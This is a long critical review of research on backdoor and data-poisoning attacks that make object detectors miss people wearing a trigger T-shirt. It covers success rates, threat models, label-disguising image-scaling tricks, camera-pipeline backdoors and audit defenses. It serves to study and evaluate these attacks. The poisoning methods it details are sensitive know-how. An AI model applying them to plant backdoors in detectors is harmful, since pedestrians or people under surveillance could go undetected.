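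The researchers chose a T-shirt because a guard may tell someone to take off a hat but would rarely tell them to take off a shirt. They had tried a hat in a preliminary test but published only a demonstration video of it, so all the measurements below are for a single shirt design.

YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet date from 2018 to 2020. Both YOLO models had learned to find people in COCO photographs before Ma and colleagues trained them on the poisoned data, so the backdoor had to override that ability.

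On 2,510 ordinary test photographs from VOC, the backdoored detectors were about as accurate as clean ones. The mAP was 86.19 for the clean YOLOv3 and 86.14 for the backdoored one, 85.15 and 86.29 for YOLOv4, and 76.50 and 76.53 for CenterNet. Accuracy differed more on some individual classes. The backdoored YOLOv3 was 3.3 points worse on aeroplanes, CenterNet was 4.7 points worse on potted plants, and YOLOv4 was 5.5 points better on cows. The attack didn't involve these classes, so the differences are probably due to chance.

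Ma and colleagues attribute the small gains to the backdoored models' extra training. If they are right, the comparison makes the backdoored models look slightly better than it should. This makes little difference to the victim, who has no clean version of the model to compare against and would see nothing odd in any of these scores.

### Nineteen short videos

The researchers filmed 19 test videos with an iPhone 11, about 11,800 frames in total. Each video was a single unedited take of 22 seconds or less. Nobody who wore the trigger shirt in the main test videos had appeared in the training images, so the detectors can't have learned to ignore those particular people.

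One video is the walk down the car-park ramp with everyone's back to the camera, which tests for false cloaking. The other 18 test the attack itself:

| Scene | Videos | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3 | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor | 1 | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera circling the wearer | 1 | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
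| Open outdoor area | 5 | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car-park ramp, walking up | 3 | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court, more than 10 people | 3 | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Crowded cafeteria | 2 | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

According to the paper's summary, the average ASR of each detector was above 98% in nearly all of the first six scenes. That is correct, since each detector fell short in only one scene, but the indoor averages were well below 98%, at 90.5% for YOLOv3 and 94.7% for YOLOv4. For both detectors, ASR was lowest in ordinary rooms at a distance of one or two metres, where you would expect the shirt to be easiest to see.

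How much a shortfall of 5 or 10 points matters depends on the attacker's goal. A car that misses a pedestrian in 90% of frames is very dangerous, but an intruder who is detected in 10% of frames may well have failed, because a few confident detections in a row can be enough to set off an alarm. If success means the wearer is never detected, the attack succeeded in 32 of the 48 combinations of detector and video in the first six scenes. In the attack's worst result, YOLOv3 detected the wearer for nearly a second of a six-second indoor video.

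The cafeteria videos are the most lifelike test. The light was poor, chairs and dining tables were in the way, and the people around the wearer didn't know about the experiment. All three detectors missed the wearer in every frame of the two videos, which total about 480 frames, or eight seconds. This was also one of the easier tests for the attacker in some respects, since the wearer stayed within 4 metres and never turned more than 10 degrees from the camera.

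### Which frames did the researchers count?

Ma and colleagues define the ASR as a share of the "tested frames", but they don't explain how they chose those frames. The choice matters when the bear isn't always in view. In one video, the camera starts behind the wearer and moves round to the front. They report that the wearer was still detected while the bear was out of sight, yet all three detectors have an ASR above 99% on this video. Both can be true only if the researchers left out most of the frames filmed from behind.

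The percentages suggest that they left out frames elsewhere too. One outdoor video, in which the wearer turns up to 90 degrees away from the camera, lasts 22 seconds. Every score the paper gives for it, including those from other experiments, corresponds to a whole number of frames out of 995, which is less than 17 seconds of video at 60 frames per second.

Leaving out back views is reasonable if the aim is to measure how reliably the detector responds to the trigger. But the ASR then applies only when the logo is in view, so the detector would detect a person walking around freely in front of one camera more often than the table suggests. The attacker could get around this with a shirt printed on both sides.

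### What made the wearer reappear?

The attack works only if the camera captures the logo clearly. Ma and colleagues say distance and lighting matter most because both affect how well the logo comes out in the image. The YOLO detectors in the study shrink each frame to 416 pixels across. By a rough estimate for a typical phone camera, a bear logo 30 centimetres wide would then span about 100 pixels at 1 metre and only 10 at 10 metres. At 10 pixels, its colour would still show, but the bear would hardly be recognisable.

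The final results only partly fit this explanation. The basketball court had the longest distances, and the attack was almost perfect there. Lighting could explain the weaker results indoors, but the paper describes the indoor lighting as normal in one place and suboptimal in another.

The wearer's angle to the camera may also explain the lower ASRs. The attack worked less well against YOLOv3 in the two indoor videos where the wearer turns on the spot, through 150 degrees in one and a full circle in the other. But its lowest ASR against YOLOv4, 87%, was in the third indoor video, where the wearer faces the camera from about a metre away, stands up and sits down again. Outdoors, even the video with side views had an ASR of at least 97% with every detector.

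We can't separate these causes with the available videos because the researchers changed the place, the light, the distance and the way people moved all at once, as one would to cover many realistic situations. To isolate the effect of lighting, they would have had to film the same walk several times, changing only the lights.

### The effect of 50 extra images

The results above come from detectors trained with 50 more poisoned images, which showed the shirt in poor light and at long distances. Ma and colleagues also report how YOLOv3 did without them. Its average ASR was 85.88% with the original 502 images and 97.88% with all 552. Some videos changed far more than others:

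| Video | ASR with 502 images | ASR with 552 images |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, wearer turns 150 degrees | 67% | 89% |
| Corridor | 79% | 98% |
| Car-park ramp, second video | 100% | 100% |
| Car-park ramp, third video | 70% | 100% |
| Basketball court, first video | 99% | 100% |
| Basketball court, second video | 72% | 100% |
| Basketball court, third video | 58% | 100% |

Adding 10% more poisoned images cut the share of frames in which the detector found the wearer from 14% to 2%. We would expect this from the toy example, because a few unlabelled examples from dim scenes can be enough to make the detector miss the wearer in those scenes, whereas more examples from well-lit scenes would make little difference there.

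The table also shows that the ASR could vary widely between takes. The second and third ramp videos have the same location, range of distances, lighting and number of people, but before the extra images the ASR was almost 100% in one and 70% in the other. The three basketball videos ranged from 58% to 99%. Something the paper doesn't record, perhaps the wearer's posture or how the shirt creased, made a difference of 30 or 40 points. With only one to five videos per scene, a scene's average can easily be far off.

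The higher figure may also overstate how well the attack does in new conditions. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of physical backdoors, describes the added samples as coming from scenarios in which the attack had performed poorly. If Ma and colleagues first saw which videos went badly and then collected training images to match, those videos were no longer a fair test. Their paper doesn't say where they took the 50 images or whether they had already tested the videos.

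An attacker who can study the target site and prepare for its lighting might therefore expect close to the 98% average. Without that preparation, the 86% average is probably a better guide, though judging by the individual videos, results could vary widely around it.

This comparison also covers only YOLOv3, with one training run for each version. With the extra images, the result on one video fell from 98.2% to 96.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. The jumps from 58% or 70% to 100% are much less likely to be chance.

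### How much can 11,800 frames prove?

Because neighbouring frames are so alike, 11,800 frames are nowhere near 11,800 separate tests.

It is more realistic to treat the 18 attack videos as 18 tests. Suppose the shirt had hidden its wearer perfectly in all of them, and call the true chance of failure in a comparable situation f. The chance of 18 successes in a row is then

(1 − f)^18

If the shirt failed in 15% of videos, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record in 18 independent videos. Even a perfect record would therefore be compatible with the shirt failing about one time in seven. If all 11,800 frames were independent tests, a perfect record would rule out any failure rate above about 0.03%. Counting the videos as 18 independent tests is already generous, because they share one shirt design, one model of phone and a small number of places.

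As with the clips of other blue shirts, the researchers reported no baseline from a clean detector, which might also have missed the wearer in some frames. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers stood in the same positions in different outfits. YOLOv9 missed them 7% of the time indoors and 8% outdoors when they wore ordinary clothes, and 27% and 23% when their clothes had a random pattern. These rates come from thermal images, so they don't carry over to the T-shirt videos, but they show that unusual clothing can hide people to some extent without any attack on the detector.

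A baseline would probably not change the main results much, because the detectors found the other people standing near the wearer under the same lighting.

A car at 50 km/h also covers ten metres in only 0.7 seconds, so a pedestrian's safety depends more on what the detector does at 30 or 40 metres, which none of the videos test. If the shirt is too small to recognise at that range, the car would detect the pedestrian at first and lose them only as it came closer. A driving system that keeps track of earlier detections might still brake.

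The detectors were already old when the final version of the study came out in 2025, and its one-stage results are the same as in the 2022 preprint. Newer models learn from missing boxes in the same basic way, so there is no obvious reason they would be immune. Zhao and colleagues used a different physical trigger to hide people from YOLOv8 at distances of up to 17 metres. But in traffic-sign tests by Dunnett and colleagues, the success rate of deleting boxes ranged from 4% to 94% depending on the detector, so the T-shirt figures may not hold for a current model.

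In the study's favour, Ma and colleagues released their images and test videos, so anyone can run a newer detector on the same footage.

### Was the shirt better than an adversarial patch?

The 2022 preprint compares the backdoor with three adversarial patterns: the patch by Thys and colleagues, the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues, and a pattern by Wu, Lim and colleagues, who printed patterns on sweatshirts for *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019).

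| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues, printed on a T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 19% | 17% |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% |
| Sweatshirt by Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | not given | 50% |
| Backdoor with the blue bear shirt | YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Backdoor with the blue bear shirt | YOLOv4 | 94.7% | 99.4% |

The backdoor looks far more effective than the patches, but no patch result in the table shares a detector or test set with a backdoor result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets differ and call the comparison qualitative, but add that their videos show more complicated scenes. That is debatable because Xu and colleagues also filmed moving people, some of them in an office, in a car park and at a busy crossroads.

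The choice of detector alone can change such figures greatly. In *VFACamou* (2026), one clothing attack's success rate ranged from 5% against YOLOv9 to 62% against FCOS. Nobody tested the bear shirt on YOLOv2 or the three patterns on the YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 models from the T-shirt study.

The studies also measured success differently. The 50% for the sweatshirts comes from still photographs of one person at ten locations, with four photographs per shirt at each. Wu and colleagues counted a full success only when the detector drew no box on the person, and put badly placed boxes in a separate category. Ma and colleagues counted a badly placed box as a success, which favours the backdoor. But Xu and colleagues ignored every detection with a confidence below 0.7, a fairly high threshold that makes it easier for a person to hide. Ma and colleagues don't give their threshold.

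Thys and colleagues designed their patch for a flat piece of cardboard, and Xu and colleagues resized it for the T-shirt test, so the low figures of 19% and 17% are weak evidence of how well the original patch worked in its intended use.

The backdoor would probably still have beaten these three patterns in a fair test, because the gap is so wide. Recent patterns would be much harder to beat. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed shirt and trousers that hid two wearers from an ordinary Faster R-CNN in 96% of test images, taken from all sides at 4 metres. The test used the same IoU limit as the T-shirt study, 0.5, and a confidence threshold of 0.5. In the same test, the camouflage outfit by Wang and colleagues did about as well at most angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect.

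Both of these outfits cover most of the body with an optimised pattern, while the bear shirt is an ordinary garment with a print on the front. The 2025 version of the T-shirt study no longer includes the numerical comparison.

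## How much control over training does the attacker need?

Ma and colleagues hid people from YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet by only adding poisoned images to the training data. Against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, poisoned data alone gave an average ASR of 14%. The average rose to 94% when they also changed how the detector was trained. An attacker who only supplies data therefore depends on which detector the victim uses, while one who runs the training can probably attack either kind.

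### Three setups

Ma and colleagues consider three ways for an attacker to reach the model. In data outsourcing, a company pays someone else to collect and annotate images, then trains the detector itself. In model outsourcing, the company hands over its images, specifies the architecture and gets back a finished detector. In transfer learning, the company downloads a pretrained detector and trains it further, for example to add new classes of object.

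| Setup | What the attacker controls | What the victim controls | What the victim can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data outsourcing | Some of the images and their annotations | The choice of detector and all of the training | The poisoned images and the finished detector |
| Model outsourcing | All of the training, including any extra images | The architecture and the original images | The finished detector |
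| Pretrained model | All of the original training | The later training | The detector before and after the later training |

Data outsourcing is the only setup in which the victim has the poisoned images, where some people have no box. Ma and colleagues argue that few victims would notice, because checking every object in every image takes a lot of work and a few missing boxes look like ordinary carelessness. In the other two setups, the attacker never has to show anyone the poisoned images. The victim receives a file of weights and can do little more than run it on test photographs.

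An attacker who runs the training can also test the shirt against the finished detector, see where it fails and train again before delivering the model. Someone who only supplies data has to guess which detector the victim will use, how large the input images will be and how long training will last. They can practise on their own detector, but they don't know how closely it matches the victim's.

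The 2022 preprint presented the one-stage results as model outsourcing, and the 2025 version presents the same figures as data outsourcing. The change is fair, since the researchers only added images to the detectors' training data. But the results may slightly overstate how well the attack works under data outsourcing, because the researchers also played the part of the victim and chose all the training settings. For example, they started the YOLO models from weights trained on COCO and then went through the data 100 times. The study doesn't show how well the attack would work if the victim chose other settings.

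### Poisoned data alone against Faster R-CNN

The average ASR of 14.26% makes the attack on Faster R-CNN look weak but consistent. In fact it nearly always failed and twice worked well:

| Scene | Videos | Poisoned data alone | With control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3 | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| Corridor | 1 | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Camera circling the wearer | 1 | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Open outdoor area | 5 | 5.3% | 95.0% |
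| Car-park ramp, walking up | 3 | 58.4% | 100% |
| Basketball court | 3 | 3.0% | 88.5% |

With poisoned data alone, the detector missed the wearer in 89% of frames in one ramp video and 81% in another. In the other 14 videos, it missed the wearer in an average of 4% of frames. A clean detector might well miss someone that often, so the backdoor may have had no effect in most of the videos.

The two successes suggest that Faster R-CNN had learned something about the shirt, though too little to hide its wearer reliably. Some of the misses could be ordinary ones, because the ramp starts in dim light and the study has no results from a clean Faster R-CNN on these videos. But the third ramp video has the same lighting, and the detector missed the wearer in only 5% of its frames. Of the three videos, it was also the one where the attack worked least well on YOLOv3 before Ma and colleagues added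 the 50 extra images.

The 2022 preprint goes too far when it concludes that two-stage detectors "cannot be backdoored merely through data poisoning". BadDet (Chan et al.), which came out a few months later, showed that the two-stage Faster R-CNN is vulnerable to poisoned data, although at a much higher poisoning rate. The 2025 abstract claims only that two-stage detectors are more resistant.

### Why would Faster R-CNN resist?

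Ma and colleagues attribute the resistance to the detector's first stage, the region proposal network. Like a one-stage detector, it treats an unlabelled person as background, but it uses only a random sample of the background at each training step. The sample often leaves out the person in the trigger shirt, so the detector gets few chances to learn to ignore them.

Some assumed numbers illustrate how large this effect could be. In the original design by Ren and colleagues, a typical image has about 6,000 reference boxes usable for training, and each step samples 256 of them.

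Suppose a photograph shows two people, one labelled and the other unlabelled and wearing the trigger shirt, and 20 reference boxes closely match each of them. Another 80 boxes fall between object and background and have no effect. The remaining 5,900 count as background, including the 20 on the person in the trigger shirt. The sample includes all 20 boxes on the labelled person, because objects have priority for up to half of the places, which leaves 236 places for background. Each background box therefore has a 4% chance (236/5,900) of being sampled. On average, the sample contains 0.8 boxes (20 × 0.04) on the person in the trigger shirt, and 44% of the time (0.96^20) it contains none.

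The labelled person therefore gives the first stage 25 times as many examples of "object" as the other person gives it of "background". This changes the result of the earlier toy example, in which the best confidence was the share of similar-looking people who had a box. If a share q of them have no box, and each of these people counts only 1/25 as much as a person with a box, the best confidence becomes

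p = (1 − q) / (1 − q + q/25)

When six in ten similar-looking people lack a box, the best confidence is now 0.94. It used to be 0.4, low enough for the detector to miss the person. More than 96% of similar-looking people would have to lack a box to bring the confidence below 0.5. The backdoor would then work only if the detector could tell the trigger shirt apart from almost everything else people wear.

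This fits both the low average and BadDet, where many more unlabelled people could make up for the sampling. It doesn't explain why the attack worked on the ramp but failed indoors, where the shirt was only a metre or two from the camera. The calculation also leaves out the second stage, which can still reject a person the first stage proposed.

Ma and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, which would have required changing only the sampling. Faster R-CNN and YOLO differ in many other ways, including the size of the input images, which was 600 pixels across for Faster R-CNN and 416 for YOLO. There is also some evidence against the explanation. When Dunnett and colleagues deleted boxes in COCO, they hid 40% of objects from Faster R-CNN but only 35% from FCOS, a one-stage detector with no region proposals. Random sampling probably contributes to the resistance, but the difference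 between one-stage and two-stage detectors is less clear than the T-shirt study suggests.

### What control of training adds

In the model-outsourcing experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 3% and changed the training procedure in two ways. One change was meant to clearly separate the network's internal representation of people in the trigger shirt from that of other people. The other was meant to make the first stage treat the wearer as background far more consistently, so that the attack no longer depended on random sampling.

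The average ASR rose to 94.0% over the same 16 videos, and the lowest result was 83%. In the two cafeteria videos, the detector missed the wearer in every frame. These results are close to the one-stage results, though a little weaker on the basketball court, where the YOLO models and CenterNet missed the wearer in 99% to 100% of frames.

The victim would have no reason to complain about accuracy, because the backdoored Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 79.78, compared with 79.81 for the clean one. Average precision for the class "person" was slightly higher with the backdoor, at 84.6 compared with 83.5.

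The large improvement is good evidence that two-stage detectors are not inherently immune. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the earlier failure, because the researchers made both changes together and don't report the effect of each alone. If most of the improvement came from the change to the network's internal representation, the random sampling may have mattered less than they think.

These results also depend on a contractor willing to alter the training code. Doing so is more deliberate than passing on badly annotated images, and much harder to explain as a mistake if discovered. But a customer who receives only the finished weights has no code to inspect.

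### When the victim retrains a backdoored detector

Someone who downloads a pretrained detector usually trains it further on their own images, which might erase a backdoor. Ma and colleagues tested this with the backdoored CenterNet, which could recognise the 20 VOC classes. They acted as a user who wanted it to detect elephants and stop signs too.

The user's training data consisted of VOC images, 300 COCO images for each of the existing 20 classes, 89 images of elephants and 69 of stop signs. The researchers kept most of the network's weights fixed for the first 50 passes through the data, then let all the weights change for another 50. The average ASR fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, and accuracy on the original classes stayed about the same in almost all cases.

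In this setup, the paper describes an attacker who can also tamper with the data used for later training. Judging by the paper's description of the data, the experiment didn't use that ability, so it applies to a more ordinary victim who downloads a backdoored model and then trains it on clean images.

The backdoor's survival seems to have depended on the wearer's distance from the camera. In the four videos where the wearer stayed within about 2 metres, the ASR was 100% both before and after the retraining. In the other 12, where people were up to 5 to 10 metres away, the average ASR fell from 98.6% to 71.4%. The lowest was 53%, in the longest of the outdoor videos.

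A likely reason is that the new training data contained many people in ordinary clothes but nobody in the trigger shirt, so nothing in it directly contradicted the rule that the detector should ignore anyone in a blue shirt with a bear. From far away, however, the shirt looks much like plain blue clothing, and the new images repeatedly taught the detector to find people dressed that way. If this is right, retraining protects a surveillance camera that watches a large yard better than one above a door.

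The drop is serious for an attacker who wants to avoid detection altogether, because the detector now found the wearer in 21% of frames, up from about 1%. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in front of a car in 79% of frames is still very dangerous.

The experiment covers one detector, one pair of new classes and one training run, so the exact size of the drop may not be reliable. The evidence that the backdoor survives is stronger, because the disappearance backdoors in BadDet also survived further training on clean images. The experiment doesn't show whether a defender could remove the backdoor by retraining for that purpose, since this user was only trying to add two classes.

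### Outsourcing a small adaptation

Newer, open-vocabulary detectors give an attacker another way to plant a backdoor. These detectors look for whatever objects the user names in a text prompt, including kinds of object that had no boxes in the training data. Users can improve such a model's performance on their own images through prompt tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that accompany the image and the text.

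In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) consider a user who has a few hundred annotated images and pays a third party to do the tuning. The third party plants a backdoor in the extra numbers that the tuning adds. For Grounding DINO, the paper's main model, there are about 0.2 million of these numbers, compared with 21 to 36 million weights in the two versions of ordinary fine-tuning that Raj and Arora tried. The attacker doesn't need access to the huge dataset used to train the original model.

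One of their six datasets consists of thermal images of people and dogs, and there the attack was meant to hide people. These are the average precision figures for "person", using COCO's stricter scoring:

| Detector | Before tuning | After tuning, no trigger | After tuning, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 42.7 | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| GLIP | 32.0 | 63.5 | 3.0 |

The user gets a detector much better than the one they started with, so they have good reason to be satisfied with the contractor. The backdoor was almost completely effective with GLIP but only partly effective with Grounding DINO.

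The ASR was 100% for both, but Raj and Arora warn that this figure can mislead. A simpler attack that tuned only the text side also had an ASR of 100% on Grounding DINO, yet average precision for people was 55.3 without the trigger and 55.8 with it, so the trigger had no effect. This can happen when the detector gives every person a confidence below the cut-off of 0.5. Everyone then counts as hidden, but average precision can stay high because it depends on how the predictions rank.

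This attack lacks some of the usual advantages of a backdoor. The trigger is a small patch that an algorithm optimises along with the prompts, so the attacker can't use an ordinary object such as a shop-bought T-shirt. The researchers added the patch to the images digitally, and the thermal dataset has only 41 test images. The patch's effect may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. In a related test, where the trigger made the detector label other vehicles as buses, changing the prompt from "bus" to "a bus" cut the success rate from 79% to 4%. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could fix this by training on several wordings.

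### Tampering with the camera instead of the detector

An attacker may not have to alter the detector. Many new cameras use a neural network to turn noisy sensor readings into a clear picture. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, planted a backdoor in such a network. When someone wears a cloak with a certain repeating pattern, the network replaces them with a plausible background, so the detector receives a picture without them.

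The researchers tested the attack on 960 frames from two videos of a man walking in the cloak. When the image network was clean, YOLO11X, a much newer detector than those in the T-shirt study, found him in 95% of the frames. With the full version of the backdoor, it found him in none, whichever of the two image networks they attacked. As in the T-shirt study, the number of independent tests is far smaller than the number of frames, and the images used to plant the backdoor came from 13 other videos in the same series. Still, a drop from 95% to zero is much too large to be chance, and this study does have a clean baseline.

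The attack also hides people from human viewers. Zhu and colleagues showed photographs to 89 people and asked them to pick out the ones with a person in them. The participants spotted the man in the cloak in 91.5% of the unaltered photographs, but in 26.8% of those that the backdoored network had processed. A cloaking backdoor in a detector can't do this, because anyone who looks at the video still sees the person.

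The network can leave the person's shadow or reflection in the picture. When an object hid nearly all of the man, the network failed to remove the visible bit of his leg. The cloak also has to cover most of the body, so it is more conspicuous than a T-shirt, at least to anyone there in person.

In the main experiments, the attacker is a dishonest vendor who controls the training of the image network but can't change its architecture or the software that runs it. Zhu and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who could only poison 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training data. The network still reacted to the cloak, but it filled the gap less convincingly at the lower poisoning rates, and YOLO11X's detection rate did not fall consistently between 1% and 2% poisoning. At 5% and 10%, their improved poisoning method evaded the detector much more often than their basic one. As with Faster R-CNN, poisoning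 the data could plant the backdoor to some extent, but controlling the training made it far more reliable.

The victim could run any check on the detector and its training data and find nothing wrong. The unprocessed sensor readings would show the person, but Zhu and colleagues assume that the camera doesn't save these readings.

### How often do attackers have this kind of access?

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compares what security researchers assume with answers from people who use AI at work. Access to training data and models was often restricted in the sample. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers studying poisoning and backdoors assume attackers can alter an impractically large share of the training data.

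This criticism applies most clearly to BadDet, with its 20% poisoning rate. The 3% rate in the T-shirt study is lower, but how realistic it is depends on where the victim gets their images. A contractor who annotates a company's whole dataset could easily leave out boxes in 3% of the images, but someone who contributes a few photographs to a dataset with thousands of contributors could not poison nearly that large a share.

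Control of training may be easier to obtain in practice, though it sounds like the more demanding assumption. Dunnett and colleagues cite the same survey in arguing that it is realistic, because companies often pay others to train their models, train on rented cloud computers or start from weights that someone else has published. Zhu and colleagues add that many users download trained models that others have uploaded to sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. An attacker who publishes a backdoored detector there doesn't need a relationship with any particular victim. However, someone has to choose the attacker's model over the well-known ones, and the attacker can't be sure where it will be used.

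Attacks on training data happen outside research. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier work that reported such cases, but note that nobody knows what share of companies give outsiders access to their training data. Those reports don't establish that anyone has used a backdoor to hide a person from a deployed detector. Researchers ran the T-shirt, prompt-tuning and camera attacks as experiments on their own models, and their scenarios, such as a self-driving car that overlooks a company's uniformed staff, are hypothetical.

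## Can poisoned images pass a check of their labels?

A victim who buys training data can inspect the images before using them. This should expose the basic cloaking attack, because some of its images plainly show a person with no box. Ma and colleagues expect victims to mistake these missing boxes for careless annotation. Whether this expectation is right depends on how many boxes honest annotators miss and how many the attacker has to leave out.

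Researchers have also found two ways to attack a detector with labels that look correct. One hides an unlabelled person in the image until the software shrinks it for training, and the other doesn't need an unlabelled person.

### How many boxes do honest annotators miss?

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts search for objects in 600 images from VOC, the dataset that supplied the clean photographs in the T-shirt study. VOC's original annotators had missed 18.6% of the objects, and COCO's had missed 13.1%.

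The missed objects include many people. When Penquitt and colleagues had 11,540 VOC images annotated again, the number of people with a box rose by 1,344, from 10,129 to 11,473. The T-shirt study used 502 poisoned images. Even if each one showed an unlabelled person, that would be less than half the number that honest annotators missed in VOC.

But most overlooked objects are small or partly hidden. VOC had 761 missing boxes across all 20 classes, counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class the new annotators clearly agreed on. The attacker's unlabelled people are probably fairly large, since the shirt has to be visible for the detector to learn it. Five hundred of them, all wearing the same shirt, would raise the number of clear omissions by about two-thirds.

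### Would an audit find the missing boxes?

If an auditor checks 100 random images from the T-shirt study's training data, an average of three or four will come from the attacker. At VOC's usual error rate, the auditor would also find about 64 accidental omissions, but only about seven would be clear. The attack could therefore account for up to a third of the clear omissions in the sample. A careful auditor would probably see the people the attacker left unlabeled, but might not suspect an attack without noticing the shirt.

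*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) explains that missing boxes are the hardest annotation errors to find because an auditor has to search the whole image for them. An auditor can find a wrong class or a badly placed box by checking only the existing boxes.

Even so, an audit may take less time than Ma and colleagues suggest. Annotators in the VOC re-annotation took 1.3 seconds on average to search an image for one class and mark what they found. At that speed, one person could check all 14,543 training images in the T-shirt study for people in about five hours. It would take longer in practice because people are the most common class, but even ten seconds per image would take only about 40 hours. Larger datasets are harder to audit. Penquitt and colleagues had 5,000 hours for annotation and still left out COCO's 118,000 training images.

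Software can narrow the search by running another detector on the images and listing the objects it finds that have no matching box in the annotations. On VOC, the best method in the 2026 study ranked these objects by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found 54% of the annotation errors, and 37% of the objects it flagged were real errors. In the 2025 study of pedestrians in street scenes, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. These methods would probably do better against a cloaking attack, because most detectors easily find a person in the foreground. However, neither study tested them on poisoned data.

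### A picture that changes when it shrinks

Photographs are usually larger than the input a detector accepts, so software shrinks them automatically. Some common resizing methods calculate each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. An attacker who alters mainly those pixels can produce an image that looks normal at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk.

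*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) was the first paper to combine this trick with data poisoning. The trick hid triggers from people inspecting the images, and the backdoors in the paper's image classifiers worked as well as they did when the triggers were not hidden.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TransCAB*, used the trick for cloaking, with the same blue bear shirt as in the T-shirt study. In one example, the full-size image shows a person and a bicycle, both with correct boxes. In the shrunken version, a second person appears, who wears the blue shirt and has no box. The detector learns from an unlabelled person, just as in the basic attack, but an auditor who checks the full-size image finds nothing wrong with its labels.

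The full-size and shrunken pictures have to show the same scene, or the boxes won't fit both. With pairs of unrelated photographs, the backdoor still hid people wearing the blue shirt, but it often hid the people and bicycles around them too.

### Twenty images were enough

The researchers measured the attack on 16 videos. Each row of the table shows one set of poisoned images and the average ASR of the detectors trained on it:

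| Input size | Share of images poisoned | YOLOv4 | YOLOv3 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 pixels | 0.14% | 91.6% | 86.4% | not tested |
| 512 pixels | 0.14% | 95.2% | not tested | 36.1% |
| 512 pixels | 0.2% | 99.0% | not tested | 83.6% |
| 512 pixels | 0.5% | 98.2% | not tested | 98.3% |

The lowest rate, 0.14%, is 20 images out of 14,041. *TransCAB* presents the results as evidence that the images transfer from one detector to another. The transfer isn't very surprising, because the disguise depends on the input size and the resizing method, not on the detector. CenterNet mostly just needed more examples.

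With so few images, the attack's success depends heavily on which ones the attacker uses. Two random sets of 20 gave average ASRs of 59% and 94% against YOLOv4. The weaker set had more pictures of people from behind, with the bear out of view. The researchers then reported three sets that met their selection criteria, with averages of 90%, 91% and 94%. The third average matches the better random set's to two decimal places, so the two sets are probably the same. The researchers derived their criteria from results on the test videos, so the attack could well do worse in new settings.

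The abstract lists Faster R-CNN among the detectors with an attack success rate above 90%, but the researchers tested it only with a backdoor that makes the detector mislabel the wearer. Ma and colleagues later wrote that, at a small poisoning rate, the attack works only on one-stage detectors.

YOLOv3 reached 86% with 20 disguised images, about the same as with the 502 undisguised ones in the T-shirt study. Since the detector receives the same kind of image either way, an attacker using the basic attack could probably leave out about 20 boxes openly and get a similar result. A random sample of 100 images would have only a 13% chance of including any of the 20 poisoned ones, and a full audit would find 20 deliberate omissions among hundreds of accidental ones. The basic attack may therefore get past many audits without any disguise, though such a small set would have room for fewer cover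 samples, which could make false cloaking worse.

### How to break the disguise

The *TransCAB* attacker has to know the victim's input size and resizing method. This is often easy, because many users keep the default settings. YOLOv4 has only three common input sizes, and the researchers estimate that about 60 images would cover all three.

But the researchers acknowledge that the disguise fails if the victim chooses an unusual input size, or first resizes each image to a random size and then to the one the detector needs. They report that the extra resize worked as a defense in their experiments, though they give no figures. Ma and colleagues say it defeats the attack "trivially".

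An extra resize makes the images harmless, but the victim won't learn that anyone tampered with them. Quiring and Rieck distinguish between preventing such an attack and detecting it. A simple way to detect it would be to inspect the images after resizing, when the hidden person is visible and has no bounding box.

The researchers also tested existing software for detecting this kind of tampering on 34 poisoned and 34 clean images, and judged it ineffective. At its best setting, it caught 19 of the poisoned images and raised no false alarms. That detection rate would still help a defender, who needs to catch only one of the 20 poisoned images to know that something is wrong. However, 34 clean images are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent, which would mean hundreds of false alarms in a dataset of 14,000.

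### Correct labels and a patch in the background

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, changed only the training images and left the annotations as they were. They pasted small squares of random noise into parts of the images where there were no objects, so the detector learned to associate the squares with background. When they put a square on an object in a test image, the detector often failed to report the object. The squares could hide objects of any class, not just people.

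They tested the attack on COCO:

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | mAP, clean → backdoored | Objects hidden | Objects hidden from a clean detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 44.3 → 43.6 | 93.5% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 53.9 → 53.6 | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 40.3 → 40.1 | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| DETR, a transformer-based detector | 100% | 39.9 → 39.1 | 50.7% | 1.6% |

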